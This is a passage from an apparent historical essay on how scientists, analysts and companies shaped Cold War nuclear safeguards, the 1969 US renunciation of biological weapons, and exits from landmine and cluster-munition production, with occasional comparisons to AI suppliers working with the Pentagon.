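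Iklé's memory of LeMay fits the two-person rule better than the locks, because the Air Force could change its own procedures without a new device. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, SAC's new long-range missile.

Accidents also made officials more worried about nuclear safety. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. But coded locks mainly prevent people from using a weapon without permission. Preventing a detonation in a crash requires switches that stay open under impact or fire, and Sandia deliberately kept the two kinds of device separate.

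The Pentagon installed locks on the Minuteman, but SAC may have defeated their purpose. A LessWrong post, *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, reproduces an account by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who told former defense secretary Robert McNamara that SAC had set the codes to zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged." If Blair was right, McNamara had believed for decades in a safeguard that SAC had disabled. The Air Force has since denied using such a code.

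### Stability instead of disarmament

Wohlstetter's work helped shape a broader theory of arms control. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had been on RAND's senior staff, said that Wohlstetter's 1958 paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had profoundly influenced him. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that the weapons themselves could lead two governments into a war neither wanted, because each might strike first if it feared a surprise attack.

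They wanted to remove that fear, and they called the resulting condition stability. Schelling and Halperin judged an agreement by whether it made either side less tempted to strike first, whereas disarmers judged it by how many weapons it eliminated. In their view, two large, well-protected forces might be safer than two small ones that a surprise attack could destroy.

The book reached members of the new Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. The book was only partly a RAND product, since it grew out of a summer study by Harvard and MIT. Contributors to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the academic journal *Daedalus*, included Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, as well as Schelling and RAND's Herman Kahn. Wiesner also attended the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists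 had been discussing nuclear dangers since 1957.

#### The Moscow hotline

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals to reduce the risk of misunderstanding in a crisis. Schelling had been warning about that risk since at least December 1960, when his *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discussed false alarms and third parties who might provoke a war, and argued for forces that could survive an attack and respond with care.

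Others besides Schelling pressed for such measures. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, publicly called for a direct line in 1960. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The crisis most likely explains why both governments acted when they did, but the arms-control specialists had given officials a reason to see a communications link as a serious security measure.

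#### The 1972 treaty on missile defenses

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side's defenses against the other's missiles. Under the theory of stability, such defenses can be dangerous. A country that strikes first destroys many of the enemy's missiles, and even a weak defense might then stop the few that remain. Its rival, knowing this, might feel pressure to strike first instead. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Soviet officials at first thought it was bizarre to call defenses destabilizing.

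The theory arguably shaped the treaty, but President Nixon, who signed it, did not accept the theory. He wanted nuclear superiority and saw political advantages in acting recklessly during a crisis. Kissinger, his national security adviser, said that political conditions, "not … the arms race as such", had caused all crises. Nixon had strong reasons to negotiate apart from the theory. In 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American missile defense system, and he wanted better relations with Moscow.

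Other people had reached similar conclusions. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes a Pentagon study he led as an Air Force officer, which found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defense for less than the defense cost. Kent says the study moved policy toward forces that could survive an attack and prepared the way for arms control. Scientists at Pugwash meetings had also made the case against missile defenses to their Soviet colleagues. Wohlstetter's work had helped inspire the theory behind the treaty, but he defended the American system during the 1969 debate, so the treaty was in part a defeat for him.

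The treaty remained in force for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It limited missile defenses, but both sides went on to build faster and more accurate weapons, some of them suited to attacking the other's missiles. The United States, for example, spent heavily on the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. The treaty only partly achieved the stability that Schelling and Halperin wanted.

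### The case against RAND

RAND's warnings contributed to public alarm about a Soviet lead in nuclear forces. In an article that Air & Space Forces Magazine also carried, Wohlstetter called the nuclear balance "precarious". Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. RAND analysts had warned in 1956 against using exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength to justify matching it. Still, politicians could easily turn a warning about unprotected bombers into a demand for more missiles.

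Critics also question the history behind the fear of surprise attack. The 1956 analysts used Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor to show that an enemy may take large risks. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* objects that American diplomatic demands had already made war with Japan very likely. If surprise attacks usually come out of political quarrels, diplomacy may prevent more wars than bomber shelters do. The shelters could still be useful, since the United States already had a quarrel with the Soviet Union.

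Other RAND work made it easier to plan a nuclear war. In 1952 the strategist Bernard Brodie suggested sparing Soviet cities at first, so that the threat to destroy them could help end a war. RAND analysts later developed plans for counterforce, or aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities, and McNamara publicly adopted a version in 1962. Its supporters wanted to give a president an option between surrendering and killing tens of millions of people. But a force that can destroy the enemy's missiles gives the enemy a reason to fire them early, which is the danger Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted to reduce.

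In a paper written during the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling advised Kennedy to choose nuclear targets for the message they would send to Soviet leaders. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy, but Kennedy never ordered such a strike. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might answer with six, and so on until someone decided to launch everything.

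Officials tried a non-nuclear version of Schelling's theory in Vietnam. John McNaughton, the Pentagon official who was unhappy with JASON's data on infiltration, was Schelling's friend and protégé. He helped plan the Rolling Thunder campaign, whose gradually increasing strikes failed to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South. Johnson and his advisers were responsible for the bombing, but Schelling's theory had given them a reason to think it would work.

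The most general charge is that RAND made nuclear war seem normal. When RAND analysts first studied the hydrogen bomb, in the winter of 1951–52, they estimated that 55 large bombs could kill 35 million Russians. Jim Lipp, who calculated that using such weapons on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even in the best circumstances, left the project after three weeks. According to American Heritage, later analysts discussed such figures casually, and RAND spread the idea that its way of thinking about the bomb was the only legitimate one. The military would have made war plans without RAND, and some RAND analysts tried to make those plans less destructive. But *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) concludes that RAND led much of the early American thinking on nuclear strategy. If so, RAND can hardly take credit for any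 stability that strategy brought without also accepting responsibility for its other effects.

### What gave RAND influence, and whether AI suppliers have it

Long contracts helped RAND's analysts because they could spend years on a question and keep pressing their case after the first briefing. Four AI developers signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 that were for about two years, and the department now wants to be able to replace any supplier quickly. Companies can pay for their own long-term research, but they can be less sure than RAND was that officials will still be listening when it is finished.

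RAND's analysts could also argue in public. In 1960 Wohlstetter used RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* to answer an Air Force general's criticism. This freedom was limited, since the 1956 study was secret and no one could quote it without permission. AI developers can publish research on how their models fail and can criticize policy, as Anthropic did. But what their cleared staff learn about military operations usually must stay secret, and Anthropic's public criticism became part of the Pentagon's case against it.

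RAND's analysts may have gained the most influence by moving into government. In 1961 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, became the Pentagon's comptroller, and Henry Rowen, who had co-written the base study, also took a Pentagon post. They could then act on ideas they had previously only recommended. Technology executives now advise the Army as part-time reserve officers, but so far they have much less authority. They also have a conflict of interest that RAND's analysts did not, because their companies sell the products under discussion. Former employees of an AI developer who joined the government permanently would be a closer parallel.

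Sandia's engineers had more in common with AI developers than RAND did, because they designed both the product and its safeguards. Stevens thinks Sandia succeeded because it could show working hardware before anyone formally requested it, whereas think tanks had ideas and contractors waited for requirements. A developer could do the same by bringing the Pentagon a tested safeguard, such as a tool that records why an officer approved a target. But Sandia had steady government funding, and Kennedy could order locks for every weapon in NATO because one civilian agency supplied them all. A developer offering a safeguard today must compete with companies that may sell their models without it.

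## Scientists and the 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons

The JASON scientists and RAND's strategists mostly advised the military on how to fight or deter wars more effectively. Other scientists wanted the United States to give up biological weapons entirely. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its biological research to defense. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences."

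Biological weapons are living microorganisms that cause disease in people, animals or plants. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) calls them a lesser known but equally dangerous part of the Cold War competition. The US Army developed them at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Their most persistent outside critic was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to show how DNA copies itself. He gave his account at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. The declassified record supports his account of the main events, but the details of private conversations depend on his memory.

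### From summer consultant to petitioner

In the summer of 1963 the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired six academics, including Meselson. It assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. With a top-secret clearance, he toured Fort Detrick, where a colonel showed him a seven-story building with fake windows. The colonel said it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores, which would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons.

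Meselson thought the best argument against the program was that biological weapons were cheap. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, which gave the United States an advantage. If the United States proved that anthrax could do a similar job for much less money, it would help its enemies catch up.

Meselson put this in papers for the agency. Its director, William Foster, suggested that the White House take up the subject, but National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy replied that his staff was too busy. Interest grew only when the West German defense minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country. The request went to a cabinet-level committee, and more officials began to read Meselson's papers.

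By then American forces were using tear gas and crop-killing herbicides in Vietnam. In January 1966, Meselson and 28 other scientists condemned this as immoral and against the national interest, The Harvard Crimson reported. That September, Edsall and Meselson (1966) asked colleagues across the country to sign a letter to President Johnson. More than 5,000 did, including 17 Nobel Prize winners, according to the signers' press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967).

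Four scientists delivered the letter on February 14, 1967, and met for an hour and a half with Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, and Adrian Fisher, the arms control agency's deputy director. They asked Johnson to order a White House policy study, stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and declare that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons.

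In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Hornig (1967) told Johnson that the scientists had thought responsibly about the problem and were not just disguising criticism of the war. He recommended a statement against first use, with an exception for riot gas and herbicides. Johnson's own Science Advisory Committee had already raised concerns about biological warfare. Defense Secretary McNamara agreed with the proposed statement but did not want to push it against the Joint Chiefs' objections without an urgent reason. The memorandum ended with two options for Johnson to approve or reject, and he marked neither.

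### Nixon's review

Meselson's access improved when Nixon chose Henry Kissinger as national security adviser. The two men had worked in neighboring buildings at Harvard, eaten lunch in the same kitchen and attended the same arms control seminar. Meselson recalls that they met by chance at Boston's airport and that Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write some papers for Kissinger and also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger later told Meselson that he had passed the novel to Nixon and that it had made a big impression.

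Meselson also lobbied Congress, starting with the young assistants who drafted senators' speeches. By his own account in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he briefed senators in a closed session on April 30, 1969. That same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote a memorandum asking Kissinger for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism to grow. The briefing is very unlikely to have prompted the memorandum so quickly, but Laird may have known that senators were taking an interest.

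Kissinger ordered the review on May 28. In a National Security Council summary, his staff concluded that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. The Pentagon's contribution was late, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October. On October 30 he chaired a 90-minute meeting of officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office, among others. They sent the review paper back for revision (National Security Council, *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). The final version laid out options for the United States to keep lethal biological weapons, keep only incapacitating ones, or limit itself to research, with or without offensive work.

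Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, collected the main declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a private research institute. The documents show unusually broad support for giving up biological weapons. The President's Science Advisory Committee recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare, buying no more material for it and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this in a letter to Kissinger on October 22. He urged wide publicity for any such decision, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Laird wanted to limit research to defense and guarding against technological surprise, and State Department staff advised their secretary to support him just before the decisive meeting.

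The Joint Chiefs were the most reluctant to give up options. Under Johnson they had opposed the statement against first use, and in early 1970 they argued for keeping toxins, the poisons that living things produce. But in 1969 they were resisting the secretary of defense as well as scientists outside the Pentagon.

Nixon's decision came a week after the council met on November 18 and closely matched the advisory committee's recommendations. It also adopted an idea of Laird's, who had told his staff that the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, wrongly combined two separate programs. The first item in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolishes the term. Separating the programs made it easier to end the biological one and keep the chemical one. Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, and kept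 a stock of them for retaliation.

### Rival explanations

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have had to infer the reasons. One is that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Meselson says that Fort Detrick had trouble persuading any of the armed services to buy them, because commanders could not plan an attack without knowing what dose would infect people. The Army determined the dose for tularemia, an infectious disease, by exposing hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, whom it then treated with antibiotics. Meselson believes the Air Force still did not want the weapon. The whole biological research program cost only about $20 million a year, so few people in the Pentagon had much to lose.

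Secret field trials had demonstrated that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, as the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker pointed out in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the program. The military's lack of interest therefore does not mean that the weapons would have failed. Meselson and the advisory committee strengthened the case that the United States could do without them, but the services' reluctance to buy them probably had more influence.

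Another explanation is the scandal over thousands of sheep that died in March 1968 near Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test site in Utah, after a test of nerve gas. The scandal brought attention to both chemical and biological programs, but, as Tucker objects, the cause was a chemical agent. The scandal therefore helps to explain why officials wanted a review in 1969, but not why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept nerve gas. The scientists added little to the scandal's effect. They had asked for a review a year before the sheep died, without success.

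Protest over Vietnam mattered more. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism, and DuBridge's letter cited public distrust as a reason to act. Nixon also wanted credit for the renunciation, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it because he lacked the public's confidence. Meselson and the other petitioners had helped make the subject respectable, since officials could not easily dismiss the 17 Nobel winners among them as antiwar demonstrators.

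Yet Nixon's decision exempted tear gas and herbicides, which the petition had asked the United States to stop using in Vietnam. A month later DuBridge was still asking Kissinger for a policy that would answer critics on this point. The government granted the petition's request for a study and largely granted its request for a no-first-use promise. Nixon could answer some of the criticism by giving up weapons that no one was using, but he refused the third request, which would have changed how American troops were fighting.

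Tucker's review found it more plausible that defense planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile developing countries. On this view, Nixon's announcement sent other governments a deliberately misleading message that biological weapons were not worth having. Meselson had been making the case against a cheap strategic weapon since 1963, and by 1969 he could make it directly to Kissinger. The planners' fear is consistent with the argument about low military value, since a weapon can be superfluous for a country with nuclear weapons and very useful for one without them. The scientists probably contributed most on this point. But Tucker credits the fear to the planners, and no public document seems to show that any of them got the idea from Meselson.

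Diplomacy also put time pressure on the review. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that summer, and the Soviet Union had brought its own proposal to the United Nations. The American ambassador there warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of documents from the review.

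Nixon would probably have ended the program without Meselson, because Laird, the State Department and the president's science advisers all supported ending it. Meselson may have helped speed up the decision, and his papers gave Kissinger arguments from someone Kissinger trusted.

### The decision on toxins

Meselson's influence is easier to trace in the later decision on toxins, which Nixon's November statement did not mention. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium but is a chemical and cannot multiply. The United States had 23,000 cartridges loaded with it. DuBridge, reasoning as a scientist, agreed that toxins were chemical agents because they do not reproduce, a classification that could have let the Army keep them.

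By February 1970 there were three positions on toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted the right to develop and stockpile toxins made by any method. Laird's department would have given up toxins from living organisms but continued research on making them by chemical synthesis, which the United States did not yet know how to do. The State Department wanted to renounce all toxins. Meselson says Kissinger recommended the middle course, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird.

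In January Meselson had privately circulated a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. By Meselson's account, Nixon took up the question in Key Biscayne, Florida, and Kissinger, unable to find the paper, telephoned Meselson's friend Paul Doty that evening. Kissinger called again later that night to say that they had found it and that Nixon had chosen to ban all toxins. Nixon's formal decision of February 20 confirms the ban.

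Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of his paper that mattered to Nixon was a section on the president's authority and credibility. That section quoted a newspaper editorial asking how Nixon could renounce one horror and accept botulism. Meselson remembers the first horror as nerve gas, but he is probably mistaken, since Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. The technical pages on shells and skin exposure apparently had no effect.

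This is good evidence of influence, though it comes from the person who would get the credit. Nixon went against his national security adviser's recommendation, so he was not just approving what the officials around him had already settled. He also gave up little, since the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin in the arsenal, which causes temporary illness, was worth further research.

### Access and independence

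Meselson had seen Fort Detrick from the inside and could telephone Kissinger, but he had a tenured post at Harvard and sold nothing to the government. Unlike most paid advisers, or a supplier such as Anthropic, he could therefore organize a public petition against the policy of the officials he was advising without risking a contract. He could also wait for another administration when Johnson's did nothing.

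Meselson's independence would have achieved much less without allies in office. The same argument that failed with Bundy in 1963 reached Nixon because Kissinger was willing to listen. Laird also wanted a similar result, for his own reasons. Meselson advises others to "go to the top", but he doubts he could have done so without knowing Kissinger.

### The convention and the Soviet breach

The decision led to disarmament. In July 1970 Laird reported plans to destroy the stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, and to halve the research budget. The Pentagon also gave up its biological laboratories at Fort Detrick. In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 other countries in signing the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans possession of these weapons and took effect in 1975. Nixon's policy has outlasted every official who made it, unlike many of the AI safeguards that the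 Pentagon adopted after 2019.

The 1969 renunciation had limits. The United States did not finish destroying its chemical weapons until 2023. Nixon's order also allowed work on offensive uses of biological agents if defense required it, and outsiders could not easily check whether work met that condition. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a secret store of toxins and disease agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of the ban. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002) describes some of the decision's unintended consequences.

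The convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a large biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, one of the program's leaders, describes it in *Biohazard*, written with Handelman. In April and May 1979 between 66 and 300 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, and the CIA brought in Meselson to help assess the evidence. In the 1990s he led a team that traced the deaths to a military facility.

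Wampler suggests that the discovery of the CIA's store probably helped motivate the Soviet program, along with older American boasts about what such weapons could do. The Soviets suspected that the United States had never stopped its own program. The Soviet program was already growing before the 1975 Senate hearings, so the revelation cannot have started it, though it may have given its managers a useful argument.

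A former Soviet arms negotiator told Meselson that a treaty could help even without inspections, because when officials meet to discuss starting a program, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out. Any such objection raised in Moscow in the 1970s failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons program, which continued in secret for the rest of the Cold War.

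## Makers and financiers who left landmines and cluster munitions

The US Army developed its biological weapons in its own laboratories, so Nixon could end the program without a supplier's help. Landmines and cluster munitions depended more on commercial companies, which had lenders and shareholders. International treaties now ban both weapons, and some of their makers and investors have left the business, mostly after governments acted.

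An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches its tripwire, and it can stay deadly for decades. A cluster munition opens above the ground and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing and then act like mines.

### How leaving could help to bring about a ban

A supplier that stops selling might deprive the weapon's maker of a part it cannot get elsewhere. Investors who sell their shares or refuse to lend might make it more expensive for the maker to raise money. Either decision could add to the weapon's stigma and lead other suppliers and governments to distance themselves from it. Companies that no longer earn money from a weapon also have less reason to lobby against a ban.

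These effects should leave different evidence. If a missing part mattered, production should have slowed or stopped without it. If money mattered, a maker should have left after losing investors or customers who objected. If stigma mattered, companies should have copied one that left earlier. If the loss of a lobby mattered, a government should have dropped its opposition after its arms makers dropped theirs.

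### The American mine makers

In *Exposing the Source* (1997), the advocacy group Human Rights Watch named 47 US companies that had helped to make antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. The report relied partly on invoices from a court case. No single company made a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many others, and government-owned factories often did the final assembly. Many parts were ordinary electronic components that could also be used in pagers or refrigerators.

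Human Rights Watch asked all 47 companies to renounce any future part in making the mines. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused in writing and 13 sent no written answer. General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems were among those that refused. Alliant had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, more than any other company.

Motorola was the first company to agree to try to keep its parts out of antipersonnel mines. A film shot in Cambodia in 1995 showed a guerrilla opening a Chinese-made mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began an internal investigation, and in May 1996 Human Rights Watch told it that American mines contained its parts too. That July, Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts intended for antipersonnel mines. It sent its subsidiaries a 40-page guide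 to the new policy.

Several smaller companies then used nearly the same words, and the president of one, TLSI, endorsed "the new Motorola policy," which is good evidence that one company's decision can influence others. Public embarrassment also changed the position of Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker that at first reserved the right to supply mine parts again. Its majority owner was the Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home. When Norwegian journalists asked the government about this, the company renounced mines within days.

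Raytheon replied that it did not generally make broad promises to stay out of a business, even one it had already left. CAPCO, a Colorado manufacturer, said it would keep supporting whatever self-destructing mines the government considered necessary. AAI, a Maryland contractor, said it had no plans to make mines but asked Human Rights Watch not to list it among the companies renouncing them.

Mines do not seem to have been a significant part of any company's income, according to Human Rights Watch, so the companies that renounced them gave up little. The largest contractor did not renounce them. In 2000 Human Rights Watch wrote again to 27 companies that had not renounced mines, and only Quantic Industries changed its position (Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*).

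### Which came first for landmines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | President George H. W. Bush signs a one-year moratorium on US mine exports, which Congress later extends |
| October 1994 | The Pentagon tells a member of Congress that it has no plans to buy antipersonnel mines through at least fiscal year 2004 |
| May 1996 | President Clinton calls for a worldwide ban but keeps the right to make self-destructing mines |
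| July 1996 | Motorola renounces mine parts |
| November 1996 | The last known US production ends |
| December 1996 | The UN General Assembly urges states to negotiate a ban, by 156 votes to none |
| April 1997 | Human Rights Watch publishes its survey |
| December 1997 | Governments sign the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, without the United States |

American mine production stopped when manufacturers finished their orders to replace mines used in the 1991 Gulf War, in 1996, and not for lack of parts. The Pentagon had said almost two years before Motorola's decision that it planned no more purchases. One supplier, Plastics Products, told a mine maker that it would stop molding parts and return the tooling, but by then the orders were finished or nearly finished.

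The export moratorium probably hurt the makers' business more. Between 1985 and 1992, at least five countries bought at least $24.7 million worth of American mines that aircraft or artillery could scatter. The makers lost that market almost four years before Motorola acted.

The main opposition to a ban in the United States came from the armed forces, and the companies' departure did not remove it either. In April 1996, 15 retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded US forces in the Gulf War, wrote that the mines were "not essential." They answered the military's argument more directly than any company could. Even so, the US government proposed five amendments that would have weakened the treaty, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, and stayed out when the other governments rejected them.

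Canada, Austria, Belgium and Norway led the negotiations. They and many other governments that wanted a treaty had already banned or suspended production at home, and American component makers had little to do with those decisions. Motorola's example may have helped American campaigners, and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had introduced the export moratorium, praised it. But it came too late to start the movement for a ban, and it did not bring the United States into the treaty. By 2005 the Pentagon was moving toward making antipersonnel mines again, according to a Human Rights Watch report covered in Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves Toward Making New Landmines* (2005).

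### Financing and the 2008 convention

Some investors and lawmakers acted against cluster munitions before there was a treaty. In 2007 the ethics council for Norway's state pension fund recommended that the fund exclude Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that made them (Council on Ethics, *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp*, 2021). Belgium banned the financing of cluster-munition makers the same year. Governments adopted the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on May 30, 2008.

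These early steps do not really show that private finance led governments. The Norwegian fund belongs to a state that was itself leading the negotiations, and Belgium acted by passing a law. Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) report in *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, written for the Dutch peace organization PAX, that only a few banks and pension funds excluded the makers while governments were negotiating. By 2018 they had found 110 institutions with such policies.

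The convention gave investors a clearer reason to leave. It bans making, using, stockpiling and transferring the weapons, and assisting anyone who does these things. It does not mention investment, but PAX argues that lending to a maker counts as assistance. By 2018, 35 governments had said they read the convention that way. Another 11 states had passed laws against at least some forms of investment: Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland.

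### Why Textron stopped

Textron made the last cluster munitions produced in the United States. It announced on August 30, 2016, eight years after the convention, that it would stop, according to Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*. In a regulatory filing, Textron gave "reduced orders" as its reason. It said that it had relied on foreign sales, which needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that the "current political environment" made approval hard to get.

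Three months earlier, the Obama administration had blocked transfers of Textron's weapon to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition had used it in Yemen. Textron's spokesman defended the weapon as "smart, reliable" and fully compliant with US policy and law, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*.

Textron's public explanations did not mention investors. PAX's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* said that financial pressure had "likely" played a part, and quoted an analyst who said that many investors, especially in Europe, had excluded the company. By 2018 PAX was saying that such pressure was at least partly responsible. It may be right, since companies have little reason to publicize that investors forced a decision. But the lost sales are enough to explain the decision, and the American government's refusal to approve exports caused at least some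 of them. Stigma probably mattered mainly through that refusal, which followed reports by human rights groups about cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen.

Textron also did not leave completely. It made its last delivery in 2017 but still had contracts in 2018 to support American and Indian stocks of the weapon. Orbital ATK, which had made the rocket motor for Textron's weapon, said it was no longer involved once Textron had finished. Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK in 2018 and inherited a contract to test how much old cluster munitions had deteriorated. It gave up that work in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021) describes that decision as a sign that stigma against the weapons was spreading.

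### Hanwha sells its cluster business

Hanwha is a better example of pressure from outside investors and customers. In 2020 it moved its cluster munitions into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI), and then sold its stake. Hanwha had planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary but reportedly decided to sell because the weapons were hurting its overseas sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*. The newspaper also reported that a sister company gave up trying to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018.

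The buyer, a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI, paid 7.8 billion won (Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*). In May 2021, Norway's ethics council recommended readmitting Hanwha, noting that KDI had taken over the production. The Norwegian pension company KLP, which had excluded Hanwha in 2008, readmitted it in November 2025 (KLP's *Decision to re-include companies* (2025)).

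Both institutions applied their rules correctly, because the rules are based on what a company makes. But most of the people who made the weapons had moved to another employer. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of* says it is unclear whether South Korea still produces cluster munitions. If it does, the exclusions changed who owned the business but did not end it.

### What PAX's figures measure

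PAX and a Belgian partner began publishing reports on investment in cluster-munition makers in October 2009. The 2016 edition found more than $28 billion invested in seven companies, according to Canada Newswire's *World's leading financial institutions in Hall of Shame*. In 2017, 166 institutions had invested $31 billion in six companies, the Cluster Munition Coalition reported. A year later, 88 institutions had invested $8.7 billion in seven companies.

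Listed investments in makers of cluster munitions fell by more than $22 billion in a year, mostly because PAX removed Textron and Orbital ATK from its list of companies after they stopped making the weapons. According to PAX's *Hall of Shame* (2018), 104 institutions left the list of investors, 63 of them because their only listed investments were in those two companies. Another 26 had made loans too old to count, and 15 had holdings below the minimum size. The asset manager BlackRock had $70.5 million in listed investments in the seven remaining makers and about $3.8 billion in Textron and Orbital ATK, which PAX now reported separately.

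The totals also include money unrelated to cluster munitions, because PAX counts any significant financial link to a company that makes them. It does so because, it argues, a company can move money between its divisions. The rule is sensible for a bank deciding whom to lend to, but the totals do not measure how much money went into the weapons. They also cannot show whether exclusion raised a maker's borrowing costs, a question that studies of divestment try to answer.

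Only seven of the 88 institutions were based in countries that had joined the convention, which PAX saw as a sign of its influence. This is some evidence of a norm. But five of the seven makers were Chinese or South Korean, and 53 of the institutions were based in those two countries, which had not joined. Companies often borrow from banks at home, so some of the pattern would exist without the convention.

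### After Russia invaded Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States, which had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, began sending Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Textron's departure could not prevent this, because the shells came from existing American stocks. Company withdrawals can stop future production, but a government can keep using what it has already bought. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

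Five countries bordering Russia then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew at the end of 2025, and Finland in January 2026, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Poland followed on February 20. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defense commission, argued that mines had slowed the Russian advance in Ukraine and that a war would bring mines to Polish soil anyway. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

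New producers are preparing to enter the market. Finland wants a million antipersonnel mines for about €100 million and hopes to make them at home by 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Its army thinks about six Finnish companies could do the work. Avaz's *Finska i Litvanija planiraju pokretanje proizvodnje protivpješadijskih mina* reported that three firms had already told the Finnish parliament's defense committee of their interest.

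The Polish manufacturer Belma expects to supply 5 to 6 million mines of all types (The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*). It was making about 100,000 a year and planned to make up to 1.2 million in 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Цензор.НЕТ's *Програма "Східний щит*. These figures include antitank mines, which the treaty allows, so they overstate the return of the antipersonnel mines it bans. Belma is state-owned, so it is unlikely to refuse the work on principle.

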